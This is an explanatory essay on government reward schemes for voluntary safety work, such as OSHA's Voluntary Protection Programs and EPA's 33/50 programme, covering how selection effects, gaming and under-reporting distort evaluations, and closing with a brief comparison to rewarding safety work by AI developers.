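# Regulatory rewards for voluntary safety work: whether they reduce harm, how they are gamed, and how to design one for AI developers

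## What governments offer for voluntary safety work, and what can go wrong

Regulators mostly work by setting rules, inspecting firms and fining those that break the rules. Many also run reward schemes, which give firms a benefit for safety work the law does not require, or for reporting their own violations. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, put the number of voluntary environmental programmes at perhaps 200 in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. Agencies run similar schemes for workplace safety.

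The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, stops routine inspections of plants that it admits to its Voluntary Protection Programs. To get in, an employer must apply, show that it has a management system (written procedures for finding, controlling and reviewing hazards) and an injury rate below its industry's average, and go through an on-site review. OSHA then reviews the plant every three to five years, according to its *Voluntary Protection Programs* page, and in between relies largely on the injury figures that the plant sends in. This arrangement may not make anyone safer. It could help the plant's own workers if the managers had to remove real hazards to get in, and workers elsewhere if inspectors spend the time they save on more dangerous sites.

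Much of the evidence on such schemes comes from four US programmes, one of them OSHA's and three of them from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA):

- 1982: the Voluntary Protection Programs. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs* (1982) notice described their purpose as "to supplement enforcement". Membership had reached 2,174 worksites by 2008, according to *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), by the GAO, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.
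- 1991: the 33/50 programme. EPA invited companies to cut their releases of seventeen toxic chemicals. As Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, explain, the name came from the national targets, which were cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995 from the level of 1988.
- 1995: the Audit Policy. EPA (2021) dates the final version to 22 December 1995. It covers firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations.
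- 2000 to 2009: the National Environmental Performance Track. EPA rewarded individual plants that had a clean compliance record, a certified management system and goals beyond the legal minimum. It closed the programme with 547 members, as Coglianese and Nash recount in *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, in The Regulatory Review.

### The kinds of reward

Agencies have offered firms six main things, apart from advice and training.

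- Recognition is public praise that a firm can show to customers, neighbours and staff. A company joined 33/50 by sending EPA a short letter that promised to cut at least one listed chemical by any amount, and EPA sent back a certificate of appreciation with its administrator's signature.
- Inspection relief is exemption from routine inspections, or a low priority for them. OSHA gives its members the exemption; EPA promised Performance Track members the low priority.
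- Penalty relief is a reduced or waived fine for a violation that the firm found, disclosed and corrected. Under the Audit Policy, EPA waives all of the part of the fine that reflects the gravity of the violation if the firm meets nine conditions. It waives 75% if the firm meets all of them except having found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system.
- Lighter paperwork means fewer reports or quicker permits. Oregon's environmental agency promised faster permit reviews to a building-products plant with a well-developed management system, an example from *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology.
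- A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a firm from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions. Some US states have passed laws that give firms immunity from penalties for violations that their own environmental audits bring to light.
- Cash usually comes as a discount on something the firm already owes. Some European governments give tax rebates to firms that agree to improve their energy efficiency.

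Inspection relief, penalty relief and lighter paperwork all reduce a firm's legal burden. Together they are usually called regulatory relief, and only a government can offer it. A private body that certifies management systems can do little for a firm beyond improving its reputation, so in theory it should be easier for public schemes to attract members and hold them to a high standard.

The relief is rarely complete. OSHA still inspects a member after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. EPA can still collect whatever money a firm saved by breaking the law, even when it waives the rest of the fine. But relief from one regulator can also lead to relief from another. Under EPA's rules on chemical accidents, plants in OSHA's scheme are exempt from audits that are based on an industry's accident record or random selection (EPA, *Are OSHA Voluntary Protection Program facilities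 exempt from audits?*). EPA also expects to give these plants low priority for its other audits, unless they have a serious accident. So if OSHA admits a plant by mistake, both agencies scrutinize it less.

### The regulator's reasons

The most obvious reason is a shortage of inspectors. OSHA had 846 inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to figures from the Labor Department's inspector general in Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The country had about 8.6 million worksites in 2009. The AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, has calculated that current staffing would allow one inspection per workplace every 191 years, as cited in Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. The federation wants more inspectors and chose a striking average, which obscures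 OSHA's focus on dangerous industries. Still, no plausible budget would let the agency watch most of the workplaces it is responsible for.

When EPA officials designed Performance Track, they reasoned that if they could identify and reward the best plants, other firms would copy those plants to earn the same treatment, and the agency could send its inspectors to the worst ones. Improving firms' performance and sorting good firms from bad are separate benefits, and a scheme may deliver one without the other.

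Firms also know their own hazards better than an inspector can. The Oregon plant belonged to Louisiana-Pacific, a large maker of building products. The company's environmental manager had teams of hourly workers go through each plant's permits, work out which jobs mattered for meeting them, and write the operating procedures for those jobs. One new procedure at the Oregon plant, which a visiting inspector would have been unlikely to think of, turned wood shavings the company had been paying to get rid of into raw material for fibreboard.

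But Louisiana-Pacific began this work under legal pressure, not for a reward. EPA had sued it over unlawful air pollution, and one of its plants was under criminal investigation. Coglianese and Nash concluded in their Issues in Science and Technology essay that the need to comply with regulation is a main reason managers adopt such systems, and that lighter oversight might therefore weaken them. This is especially a problem for inspection relief, because the reward removes some of the pressure that produced the good behaviour. Some employees at OSHA's member sites similarly told GAO that sites might let their standards slip once the application and the first review were over.

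Governments also use voluntary programmes to address risks that the law does not yet cover. Some of the first programmes dealt with toxic releases that no rule limited, and many later ones have dealt with greenhouse gases. An agency can often start a scheme without new legislation, which is attractive when the legislature is deadlocked. But Coglianese and Nash argue that a scheme can give the impression that somebody is handling the problem, and so reduce the pressure on politicians to pass a stronger rule. The schemes also cost money to run. EPA spent about $352 million on its voluntary programmes in 2006.

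The companies that build the most capable AI models are now in a similar position. They know far more about their systems than any public inspector does, and the law requires only part of the safety work they could do. Some legislators have proposed rewarding the rest, for instance with protection in court. This raises the same question as OSHA's scheme, which is whether the reward would make anyone safer.

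### Improvement, selection and gaming

If a scheme's members report fewer injuries than other firms in their industry, there are three possible explanations.

The first is additional improvement, meaning safety gains that would not have happened without the scheme. Employees at one of OSHA's member sites told GAO that the programme had led to the repair of several safety problems that workers had been trying to get corrected for years. A few interviews can show that this happens, but not how common it is.

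Selection occurs when the firms that join a scheme were already safer than others, or unusual in some other way. OSHA's scheme selects by design, because a low injury rate is a condition of entry. OSHA officials told GAO that the best measure of the programme's performance was that members consistently reported injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. That figure doesn't show that membership reduces injuries, because a scheme that admits only sites with low rates will have members with low rates even if membership changes nothing. Traits other than safety may also influence which firms join. Coglianese and Nash found that Performance Track's members stood out for their liking for publicity and outside contact, and called these plants "organizational extroverts".

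Gaming means earning the reward by changing what is measured or reported without reducing the harm. When a program requires a low injury rate for entry, a manager can lower the rate by preventing injuries or by discouraging workers from reporting them. Some workers at member sites told GAO that their managers used the requirement to discourage reporting. Gaming can also happen without pressure or lies. Companies in 33/50 estimated their own chemical releases, and Coglianese and Nash point out that a company may be able to report a reduction by estimating more carefully, without releasing any less.

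All three accounts can be true of the same scheme, and even of a single plant. In an invented example, the average plant in an industry has 4.0 injuries a year per 100 workers, while members of a scheme report 2.0. Plants that closely resemble the members but never joined have 2.4. A check of the members' medical records shows that their real rate is 2.2. The members' apparent advantage over the industry is 2.0 injuries per 100 workers. Selection accounts for 1.6 of that, since similar plants achieved it without the scheme (4.0 minus 2.4). Under-reporting accounts for another 0.2 (2.2 minus 2.0). The remaining 0.2, a tenth of the apparent advantage, is additional improvement. The agency could truthfully announce that its members report half the injury rate of their industry, but readers would learn almost nothing from this about what the scheme had achieved.

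In the invented example, an evaluator needs a comparison with similar plants outside the scheme to find the figure of 2.4. Without that comparison, selection looks like improvement. Finding the figure of 2.2 also requires somebody to check the members' records, because undetected gaming looks like improvement too.

### When it pays to reward firms that are already safe

A scheme that mainly attracts firms that were already safe can still reduce harm if it helps the regulator tell safe firms from dangerous ones, though it fails if its only purpose is to change its members. A routine inspection at a plant the regulator knows is safe will prevent very little harm, while the same hours at a dangerous plant may prevent a good deal. Exempting the safe plant to free up those hours can therefore reduce injuries overall, even though the safe plant does nothing new.

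Inspection relief saves a regulator time only if reviewing which firms deserve it takes less time than the inspections it replaces. GAO reported that OSHA's first on-site review of an applicant usually lasted about four days and involved three to five of the agency's staff, or roughly 12 to 20 staff-days. If later reviews took as long and happened every three to five years, they would take about 2.5 to 7 staff-days a year for each site. Over ten years that is at least 24 staff-days, so exempting a site that would otherwise have had one routine inspection in that period saves time only if the inspection would have taken longer than that. This comparison somewhat overstates the work for OSHA's staff, because trained volunteers from other member sites do part of it. The reviews also improve safety, because a site has to correct any hazards the reviewers find before it can join. Even so, inspection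 relief frees much less time than it might seem to when routine inspections are already rare, as they are at regulators with too few inspectors.

The regulator must also spend the time it saves on the dangerous firms. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* includes plans to expand the membership of the Voluntary Protection Programs, limit the use of firms' self-audit results in enforcement, and lower penalties for employers who act in good faith. The agency says it will aim its enforcement at the most egregious and persistent violators. But under the same request, enforcement staff would fall from 1,176 full-time posts to 1,072. Attrition accounts for 65 of the lost posts, and the other 39 represent time that experienced enforcement staff will spend advising employers during inspections. OSHA's head, David Keeling, told Bloomberg Law that he wanted to start filling 180 vacant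 inspector positions (*Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority*, 2026). Unless that hiring happens, OSHA will exempt more safe sites without gaining any inspectors for the unsafe ones.

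## Measuring whether a scheme reduced harm

To find out whether a scheme prevented injuries, an evaluator has to compare the members' injury record with the one they would have had without joining. Nobody can observe that second record, so the evaluator must estimate it from other firms. The industry average is a poor estimate because it includes firms that could never have qualified for membership.

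In a second invented example, a scheme's members had 3.0 injuries a year per 100 workers before they joined and have 2.4 now. Over the same years, the rate at similar firms that never joined fell from 3.1 to 2.6. The industry average stayed at 5.0 throughout.

The members' injury rate is now 52% below the industry average, but they were already 40% below it before they joined. Their rate has since fallen by 0.6, and the rate at similar firms fell by 0.5 without any scheme, perhaps because the whole industry bought safer machinery. The estimated effect of the scheme is what remains:

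(3.0 − 2.4) − (3.1 − 2.6) = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

A reduction of 0.1 injuries per 100 workers a year is worth having, since it would mean 100 fewer injuries a year among 100,000 workers, but it is very hard to detect. Even if every injury were independent, the evaluator would need records for about 440,000 workers in each group, before and after, for the estimate to be twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. So a study can easily miss a small but real effect, and a study of only a few firms can show a large effect by chance.

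### Finding a fair comparison

In a matched comparison, the evaluator pairs each member with non-members of the same industry, size and past injury rate. This assumes the matching covers everything that influences both joining and injuries. A plant manager's concern for safety could influence both, but public records don't show it.

The subtraction in the example is called difference-in-differences. It compares each group with its own starting point, so lasting differences between the groups, such as more careful managers, don't distort the result, even if nobody recorded them. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the scheme. That assumption fails if firms tend to join when they are about to improve anyway, for instance because they have just ordered new equipment. An evaluator can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts for several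 years beforehand, but this doesn't prove that they would have continued to.

The measured effect also depends on the starting year. If plants fix hazards in order to qualify, an evaluator who uses a "before" figure from the month of admission will miss the effect of those repairs. But one who uses a figure from many years earlier will credit the scheme with improvements it didn't cause.

An instrumental variable is something that led some firms to join the scheme but could not have affected their injuries in any other way. Suppose an agency invites a randomly chosen half of an industry, and 30% of the invited firms join, compared with 10% of the others. Later, the invited half averages 2.98 injuries per 100 workers and the other half 3.00. If the invitation affected injuries only by leading firms to join, the extra 20% of firms that joined must account for the whole gap of 0.02, so joining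 reduced their injuries by an average of 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 0.1 per 100 workers. The calculation is wrong if the invitation itself made managers more careful, or if the agency chose whom to invite by their safety record.

Some studies use a related method called selection correction. The evaluator uses each firm's recorded traits to estimate how likely it was to join, then uses that estimate to adjust for unrecorded traits that may have affected both joining and harm. The result can depend heavily on whether the model of joining is right.

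Random assignment is the way to measure a scheme's effect that needs the fewest assumptions. An agency could hold a lottery among qualified applicants, give the reward to the winners, and later compare them with the losers. The two groups would initially differ only by chance, so the comparison would be fair as long as both groups were large, few firms dropped out of the study, and the winners did not influence the losers. However, the comparison would miss the benefit of any hazards that both groups had fixed to qualify. To measure that benefit too, the agency would have to choose at random which firms to invite to apply. Researchers have used random selection to measure the effect of workplace inspections in California.

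### Lucky years, leavers and missing records

Injury rates rise and fall by luck, especially at small plants. A plant with 50 workers and a long-run rate of 4.0 injuries per 100 workers a year has two injuries in an average year, but in about one year in seven it will have none. If it applies after such a year, it will look exceptionally safe on entry, and its rate will then probably rise even if nothing about the plant changes. In such cases, this regression to the mean makes a scheme look worse than it is.

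It can also make a scheme look better. Mexico's Clean Industry Program gave firms two years without inspections once they had hired an auditor and corrected the violations the auditor found. According to Coglianese and Nash, the programme tended to attract larger and dirtier plants that had been fined before they joined. After the two years, members were no more likely than other plants to be fined. The programme may have improved their compliance, but some may have joined after an unlucky run of fines that would have ended anyway. Averaging several years of records from before each firm joined reduces this problem.

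Members leaving a scheme creates a different bias. If eight members have a rate of 2.0 and two others of the same size have a rate of 7.0, the average is 3.0. When the two firms with the higher rate leave, the average falls to 2.0, though no firm has become safer. EPA's Performance Track had 547 members when it closed, but *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) reports that 783 had belonged at some point. Evaluating only the final members would therefore leave out 30% of those that had joined. The remedy is to keep counting firms after they leave.

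Evaluators also need a measure of harm that the reward does not distort. Inspection relief lowers the number of recorded violations because inspectors find fewer when they visit less often. A fall in exempted firms' recorded violations is therefore weak evidence that they are complying better.

### The 33/50 programme

EPA's 33/50 programme shows how much these choices can matter. Economists have studied it for more than a decade, using largely the same public data, and still disagree about whether it worked.

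The data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. EPA launched 33/50 in 1991, soon after creating the inventory. EPA first wrote to the 509 companies with the largest releases of the seventeen target chemicals, then to 4,534 more that July, according to *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008). By 1995 it had invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 (about 13%) had joined. Those members accounted for 58.8% of the target releases in 1990. A scheme's total effect depends on how much harm its members cause as well as how many there are, so 33/50 could have mattered even though most invited companies did not join.

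Joining committed a company to very little. Innes and Sam write that members had to file a plan for reducing their releases, and that more than 82% named a specific target. But EPA set no penalty for dropping out (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*).

By EPA's account, the programme reached its final goal, a 50% cut, in 1994, a year early. But the goals measured cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began. A company that cut its releases from 100 tonnes in 1988 to 50 tonnes in 1990 had met the 1995 goal before EPA wrote to it. In a conference draft, *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, Bi and Khanna (2008) found that total releases of the target chemicals fell by 29.5% between 1988 and 1991, and by 57.6% between 1988 and 1995. On those figures, about half of the reduction came before the programme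 had much time to take effect, and the 1992 goal of a 33% cut was nearly met by 1991. The draft also cites a lower EPA estimate, in which the early reduction was 28% of the total.

Factors other than the programme were clearly reducing these releases. The first inventory data had brought companies bad publicity. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* reports that an advertisement naming large polluters led several of them to approach EPA at once with promises to improve. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, already required companies to phase out two of the seventeen chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. New air pollution rules for the target chemicals were also coming.

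Starting the count in 1990 removes most of the early cuts. Between 1990 and 1996, members' releases of the target chemicals fell by 59.3% and non-members' by 42.9%, according to EPA figures that Innes and Sam cite. Releases of chemicals outside the programme fell by only 25.3%. So even companies that never joined cut the target chemicals much faster than industry cut other chemicals. The most likely reason is pressure from publicity and coming regulation, though EPA's letters may also have influenced some non-members. If so, a comparison with non-members would understate what the programme achieved.

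### The rival estimates

The gap of about 16 percentage points between members and non-members could be an effect of the programme or a result of selection, since the two groups were very different. In Innes and Sam's sample, members averaged about 34,000 employees, compared with 5,000 at non-members, and 42% of members had faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act in 1989 or 1990, compared with 10% of non-members.

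Three pairs of researchers concluded that the programme reduced releases. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry. Innes and Sam studied a wider range of manufacturers, and Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied individual plants. The figures below come from Bi and Khanna's 2008 draft, and their published article found an effect in the same direction. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, instead attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme, and they reached a similar conclusion in a later study of plants. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) found that the results varied by industry and by whether the chemicals went into air, water or land.

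| Study | Sample | Method | Estimated effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon, 1999 | Chemical companies, 1989–93 | Selection correction | A cut in releases, which later authors put at about 28% or at under 19% |
| Gamper-Rabindran, 2006 | Plants, with every plant of a member company counted as a member | Change in releases from before to after, adjusted for the likelihood of joining | Mixed; no benefit in the chemical industry without the two ozone-depleting chemicals |
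| Vidovic and Khanna, 2007 | Manufacturers in 19 industry groups, 1991–95 | Adjustment for the likelihood of joining, earlier cuts and yearly trends | None |
| Innes and Sam, 2008 | 319 manufacturers, 1989–95 | Selection correction, with each company compared with itself over time | A cut of over 45% of members' 1990 releases |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2011 | 2,034 plants of 197 member companies; 126 of the plants had signed up themselves | Instrumental variables, allowing for the previous year's releases | Not statistically significant in two of three main models |
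| Bi and Khanna, 2008 draft | 12,463 plants, 860 of them members | Instrumental variables, allowing for the previous year's releases | A yearly rate of reduction 35% higher |

Coglianese and Nash give Khanna and Damon's figure as 28%, while Innes and Sam give it as less than 19%. Both are well below Innes and Sam's own estimate.

### Why the studies disagree

Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the benefit Khanna and Damon had found disappears once the analysis allows for cuts before 1991 and for changes that affected all firms. But Innes and Sam also allowed for yearly changes common to all firms, and still found a large effect. Members in their sample had cut their releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5% for non-members, which counts against the idea that companies joined mainly to claim credit for cuts they had already made. The early baseline inflates EPA's overall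 total, but it doesn't clearly explain why members did better than non-members after 1991.

The ozone-depleting chemicals matter more in some industries than in others. They made up about 14% of the target releases in 1988, but Bi and Khanna report that they fell by 86% during the programme, while the other fifteen fell by 40%. A member that used a lot of them could show a large reduction just by obeying the treaty. This would explain Gamper-Rabindran's result in the chemical industry. However, Bi and Khanna found that the programme also reduced releases of the other fifteen chemicals.

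The studies also differ in which plants they count as members. A company counted as a member even if only one of its plants took part. In Bi and Khanna's data, member companies owned more than 5,800 plants, and only 1,033 of those had signed up. When Bi and Khanna treated every plant of a member company as a member, the estimated effect fell from 35% to about 6%. Dilution alone would produce almost exactly this drop, since about 18% of the plants had signed up and 18% of 35% is about 6%. Studies of whole companies may therefore miss an effect that is confined to a few plants. But plant-level data can make selection bias worse. If a company enrolled the plants where it already planned to cut releases, those plants would outperform the rest even if the programme did nothing.

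Vidovic and Khanna's later study tried to address this by comparing plants within member companies. A plant that signed up earned no recognition beyond what its parent company already received, so the study tests whether a plant's own commitment made a difference without an added reward. It is a weaker test of the programme as a whole, because a company could keep its promise by cutting releases at plants that had never signed up individually, and the study counts those plants as non-members.

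The choice of sample also affects the result. Vidovic and Khanna needed financial data, so their main analysis covers only companies with publicly traded shares. In that sample, member companies cut their releases by 42.4% between 1991 and 1995 and non-members by 43.6%, so members did no better than non-members. But among all the companies in EPA's records, members cut theirs by 41.8% and non-members by 30.4%.

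Even the finding of no effect is uncertain. In the first of the study's main models, the best estimate is that signing up lowered a plant's releases by about 43%, given its releases the year before. But only 126 plants signed up, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a cut of about 75% to an increase of about 29%, so the programme could have been very successful or useless. A third model, which accounts for government inspections, shows a statistically significant reduction, although the paper's conclusion says that none of the analyses found one. The sceptics' best support comes from a check on a larger sample of 8,583 plants, 792 of them members, which found no significant effect in any model.

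The favourable estimates have a different weakness. They are much larger than the differences in the raw data. In Innes and Sam's sample, members' releases fell by an average of 50.4% from 1991 to 1995 and non-members' by 33.9%, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. An effect of 45% implies that without the programme, members would have made only small cuts while other companies cut by a third. That is possible, since members had been improving more slowly before 1991, but most of the estimated effect therefore comes from the statistical adjustment.

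Bi and Khanna's draft has the same problem. It calculates that a typical member plant's releases would have fallen from 109,000 pounds in 1990 to 19,000 in 1995, about half the 39,000 pounds it would have released if it had followed the non-members' path. In Vidovic and Khanna's larger sample, total releases fell by 50.9% for members and 38.6% for non-members, so members' releases were only about a fifth lower than if they had matched the non-members' decline. The estimates for a typical plant and for total releases are not strictly comparable, because large polluters dominate the totals. But when Vidovic and Khanna applied Bi and Khanna's method to their own data, they found signs that joining had increased releases.

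The instrumental variables are also open to question. Bi and Khanna relied partly on whether a plant's parent company was in the first two rounds of invitations. EPA invited the largest polluters first, and these companies faced more publicity and probably had more cheap ways to cut pollution. An early invitation could therefore coincide with a faster decline in pollution even if the programme had no effect.

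The favourable studies agree on timing. Innes and Sam found that 70% to 85% of the effect came in 1992, the first full year. Bi and Khanna found that plants which joined in 1991 made the largest cuts, while those that joined later did no better than non-members. EPA's request may have prompted companies to make easy changes they had been neglecting. Or the early joiners may already have had cuts under way, since a company can rarely redesign a production process within a year of being asked. The evidence is consistent with either a modest effect among early joiners or no effect.

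Innes and Sam also found that members received relief from enforcement, although EPA had stated in 1992 that joining would bring none. They estimate that by 1995 membership had reduced inspections of a company's plants by 26% to 37%, depending on the model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%. Companies that had recently faced enforcement were more likely to join. Many members may have expected this gentler treatment, so 33/50 may not be a pure test of public recognition.

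### Evidence from several programmes

Pooling results from many studies can reveal effects too small for any one study to detect. Darnall and Sides did this in 2008 with nine studies from 1999 to 2007, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a trade-press report. They found the performance of voluntary environmental programmes disappointing. Darnall suggested that this was partly because the programmes' goals were weak, and that companies outside them may have been setting harder goals.

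Reviews that compare programmes without pooling the numbers have reached similar conclusions. A set of case studies in the magazine Resources (2007) found no convincing evidence of dramatic improvements and concluded that voluntary programmes are hard to recommend where the aim is a major change in behaviour. Coglianese and Nash's 2016 review concluded that any effects researchers find are generally small. Most of the apparent gains from EPA's Strategic Goals Program came before it started. The effect of another EPA programme, Climate Wise, lasted at most one or two years. Members of a third programme, Climate Challenge, reduced their emissions no more than non-members did.

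These findings make large effects from similar programmes unlikely, but a pooled average can't show how well a new scheme would work. Darnall and Sides combined different outcomes, including pollution, recycling and time spent out of compliance, so their average does not describe any one kind of harm. Combining studies also doesn't remove a bias they share. If companies that were about to improve tended to join, every study that failed to correct for this would exaggerate the benefit, and so would the average. Most of these programmes also offered little beyond recognition and advice, so their results are weak evidence of what a stronger reward, such as protection from lawsuits, would do.

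Schemes meant to prevent rare disasters are harder to evaluate. Plants report their chemical releases every year, which gives researchers thousands of measurements. But suppose a scheme aims to prevent a type of accident that happens on average once in every 1,000 years of a plant's operation. Without the scheme, 500 member plants would have about five such accidents in a decade. If the scheme prevented half of them, an evaluator would see two or three, and the drop could easily be luck. The agency running such a scheme has to judge it mainly by more frequent events, such as near misses or failed safety tests, and must first establish that these predict the disasters it wants to prevent.

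## Deciding whether to reward results or procedures

An agency can reward firms for safety results, meaning low rates of injury, accidents or pollution, or for safety procedures, such as a management system or a trained safety committee. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs require both.

Rewarding results lets each firm find the cheapest way to prevent harm, and avoids rewarding paperwork that prevents none. But firms usually count their own incidents, so they can under-record them. The harm must also be common enough for the count to distinguish safe firms from dangerous ones. Suppose a well-run chemical plant has a major explosion every 1,000 years on average, and a badly run plant has one every 100 years. The well-run plant has a 99% chance of going a decade without an explosion, and the badly run plant has a 90% chance. If the agency rewards plants for a decade without an explosion,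 about nine out of ten badly run plants will qualify.

A reward for procedures doesn't have this problem, because an inspector can find out today whether a plant tests its pressure valves. But a firm can write a procedure and then ignore it.

### How a reward moves effort

When people have several tasks but are rewarded for only one, they tend to put more effort into that one, even if the others matter more. Economists call this the multitask problem.

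In an invented example, a plant's safety staff split 40 hours a week equally between machine guards and pressure valves. An hour spent on guards prevents an expected $100 of harm, mostly cuts and broken fingers. An hour spent on valves prevents $300, because a faulty valve could cause an explosion that kills many people. The staff prevent $8,000 of expected harm a week (20 × $100 + 20 × $300).

The government then offers a reward for a low injury count. Explosions are so rare that work on the valves almost never changes the count, so the staff move ten hours from valves to guards. The plant now records fewer injuries and earns the reward without anyone lying or breaking a rule. But the staff prevent only $6,000 of harm a week (30 × $100 + 10 × $300), a quarter less than before.

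Under-reporting is a worse version of the same problem. An hour spent persuading workers not to report minor injuries prevents no harm, but it may lower the number of reported injuries more than an hour spent on machine guards.

Rewarding procedures also changes how staff spend their time. If the reward depends on documents, staff will spend more time writing them and less on other work, and a larger reward will cause a larger shift. So if an agency can measure only some of the work that matters, a small reward may do more good than a large one.

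### How far to trust injury counts

There is good reason to suspect under-reporting in schemes that reward low injury counts, but little evidence of how common it is. GAO's interviews at OSHA's member sites, for example, can't show how many injuries went unrecorded.

Fear can suppress reports even without a formal reward. Transocean, a drilling company, operated the rig in the 2010 BP oil spill. In a survey of its crew weeks before the blowout, 46% thought that some of their colleagues were afraid of being punished if they reported a hazard, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The survey asked about hazards rather than injuries, so it is only indirect evidence.

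Firms also have a financial reason to hide injuries whether or not they join a scheme, because insurers generally charge more for workers' compensation when a firm has a bad claims record. Comparing members with non-members can therefore show, at most, the extra under-reporting that the scheme causes.

More careful reporting can also make a firm's results look worse. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, warn that chemical firms in a voluntary programme may report their emissions more carefully than other firms do, and so appear to pollute more. A good management system may at first raise a plant's injury count, because staff start recording injuries they used to ignore. A scheme that rewards low counts would then penalise the plant for keeping better records.

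Comparing minor injuries with serious ones can help detect under-reporting, because a manager may be able to talk a worker out of reporting a sprained wrist but will find it much harder to hide an amputation. If a scheme's members record 40% fewer minor injuries but just as many serious ones, under-reporting is a likely explanation, but the members might also have prevented slips and strains without making their most dangerous machines any safer. A similar fall in both kinds is better evidence that injuries really fell.

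### Procedures on paper and in practice

California requires employers to have a written injury prevention programme, train workers, find and correct hazards, and investigate the causes of injuries. These duties are mandatory rather than voluntary, but they make it possible to compare the written programme with the practice it describes.

RAND, a research organisation, found that injury rates fell by more than 20% over two years at firms that state inspectors had cited for failing to carry out the specific duties in these rules (Insurance Journal, 2012). Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, if inspectors looked harder at firms that had just had a bad year. But inspectors penalised missing paperwork more often than failures to carry out the duties. They cited those failures in only about 5% of inspections, while in another 20% they cited only the requirement to have a written programme,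 which carried a fine of $150.

ISO 14001, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the best-known certified management system for environmental protection. To earn the certificate, a plant reviews its environmental practices, makes a plan for improving them, decides who is responsible for what, and usually pays an outside auditor to check the system. Setup and auditing can cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. But a plant can keep its certificate without showing that it complies with the law any better than before.

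Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compared 151 certified US plants with 3,558 uncertified ones. They estimated that certification reduced the time a plant spent violating clean air rules by about 25 days a year, after allowing for the plant's earlier compliance and its likelihood of seeking certification. The effect was somewhat smaller among plants with a perfect compliance record, which had less to correct.

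This estimate is much larger than the raw difference. Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. The paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, so one of these figures is probably wrong. The other three weeks of the estimate come from the statistical model, which implies that the certified plants would have done worse than the others without certification. That is possible, since plants with middling records were the most likely to join. But the study measures compliance during 2000 and 2001 and counts every plant certified by December 2001, so some of the good compliance may have come before the certificate.

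OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a similar standard for worker safety. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) used certification companies' records and government injury data to examine whether certified workplaces in the United States were safer. The certified workplaces were safer, for two reasons. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones that did not (a selection effect). Their injuries then fell by 20% compared with matched workplaces, according to a summary of the research by BSI, a company that sells certification.

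A certificate that identifies safer workplaces helps a customer looking for a safe supplier, whether certification made those workplaces safer or they were safer already. An agency deciding whether to pay firms to get certified should count only the safety improvements that certification causes.

BSI also reports the fall for injuries of every severity, which makes under-reporting a less likely explanation. Despite the matching, firms may have sought certification as part of a wider safety drive that would have happened anyway.

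*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found better safety after certification, at 211 manufacturers listed on US stock markets. The gains were larger at firms with complex and tightly coupled operations, where a fault in one step can quickly spread to the next. That is encouraging for schemes meant to prevent disasters, although these firms too had chosen to be certified. The evidence for ISO 45001 is weaker so far. In a sample of 100 organisations, *Enhancing OSH Performance* found lower injury rates at certified ones than at uncertified ones, but it did not follow either group over time, so selection could explain the whole difference.

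### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows what can happen when nobody outside a firm checks its procedures. The industry's trade association launched the programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

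The codes did not set a pollution level that companies had to meet. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the duty to keep reducing its waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

Members also had to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 member facilities with nine questions about those policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaign group repeated its test in 1998, only 25% of facilities were willing and able to share the required information, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

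The industry still benefited from the programme. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the programme began.

King and Lenox examined the toxic releases of about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same lines of business, and after the programme began they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but that comparison relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

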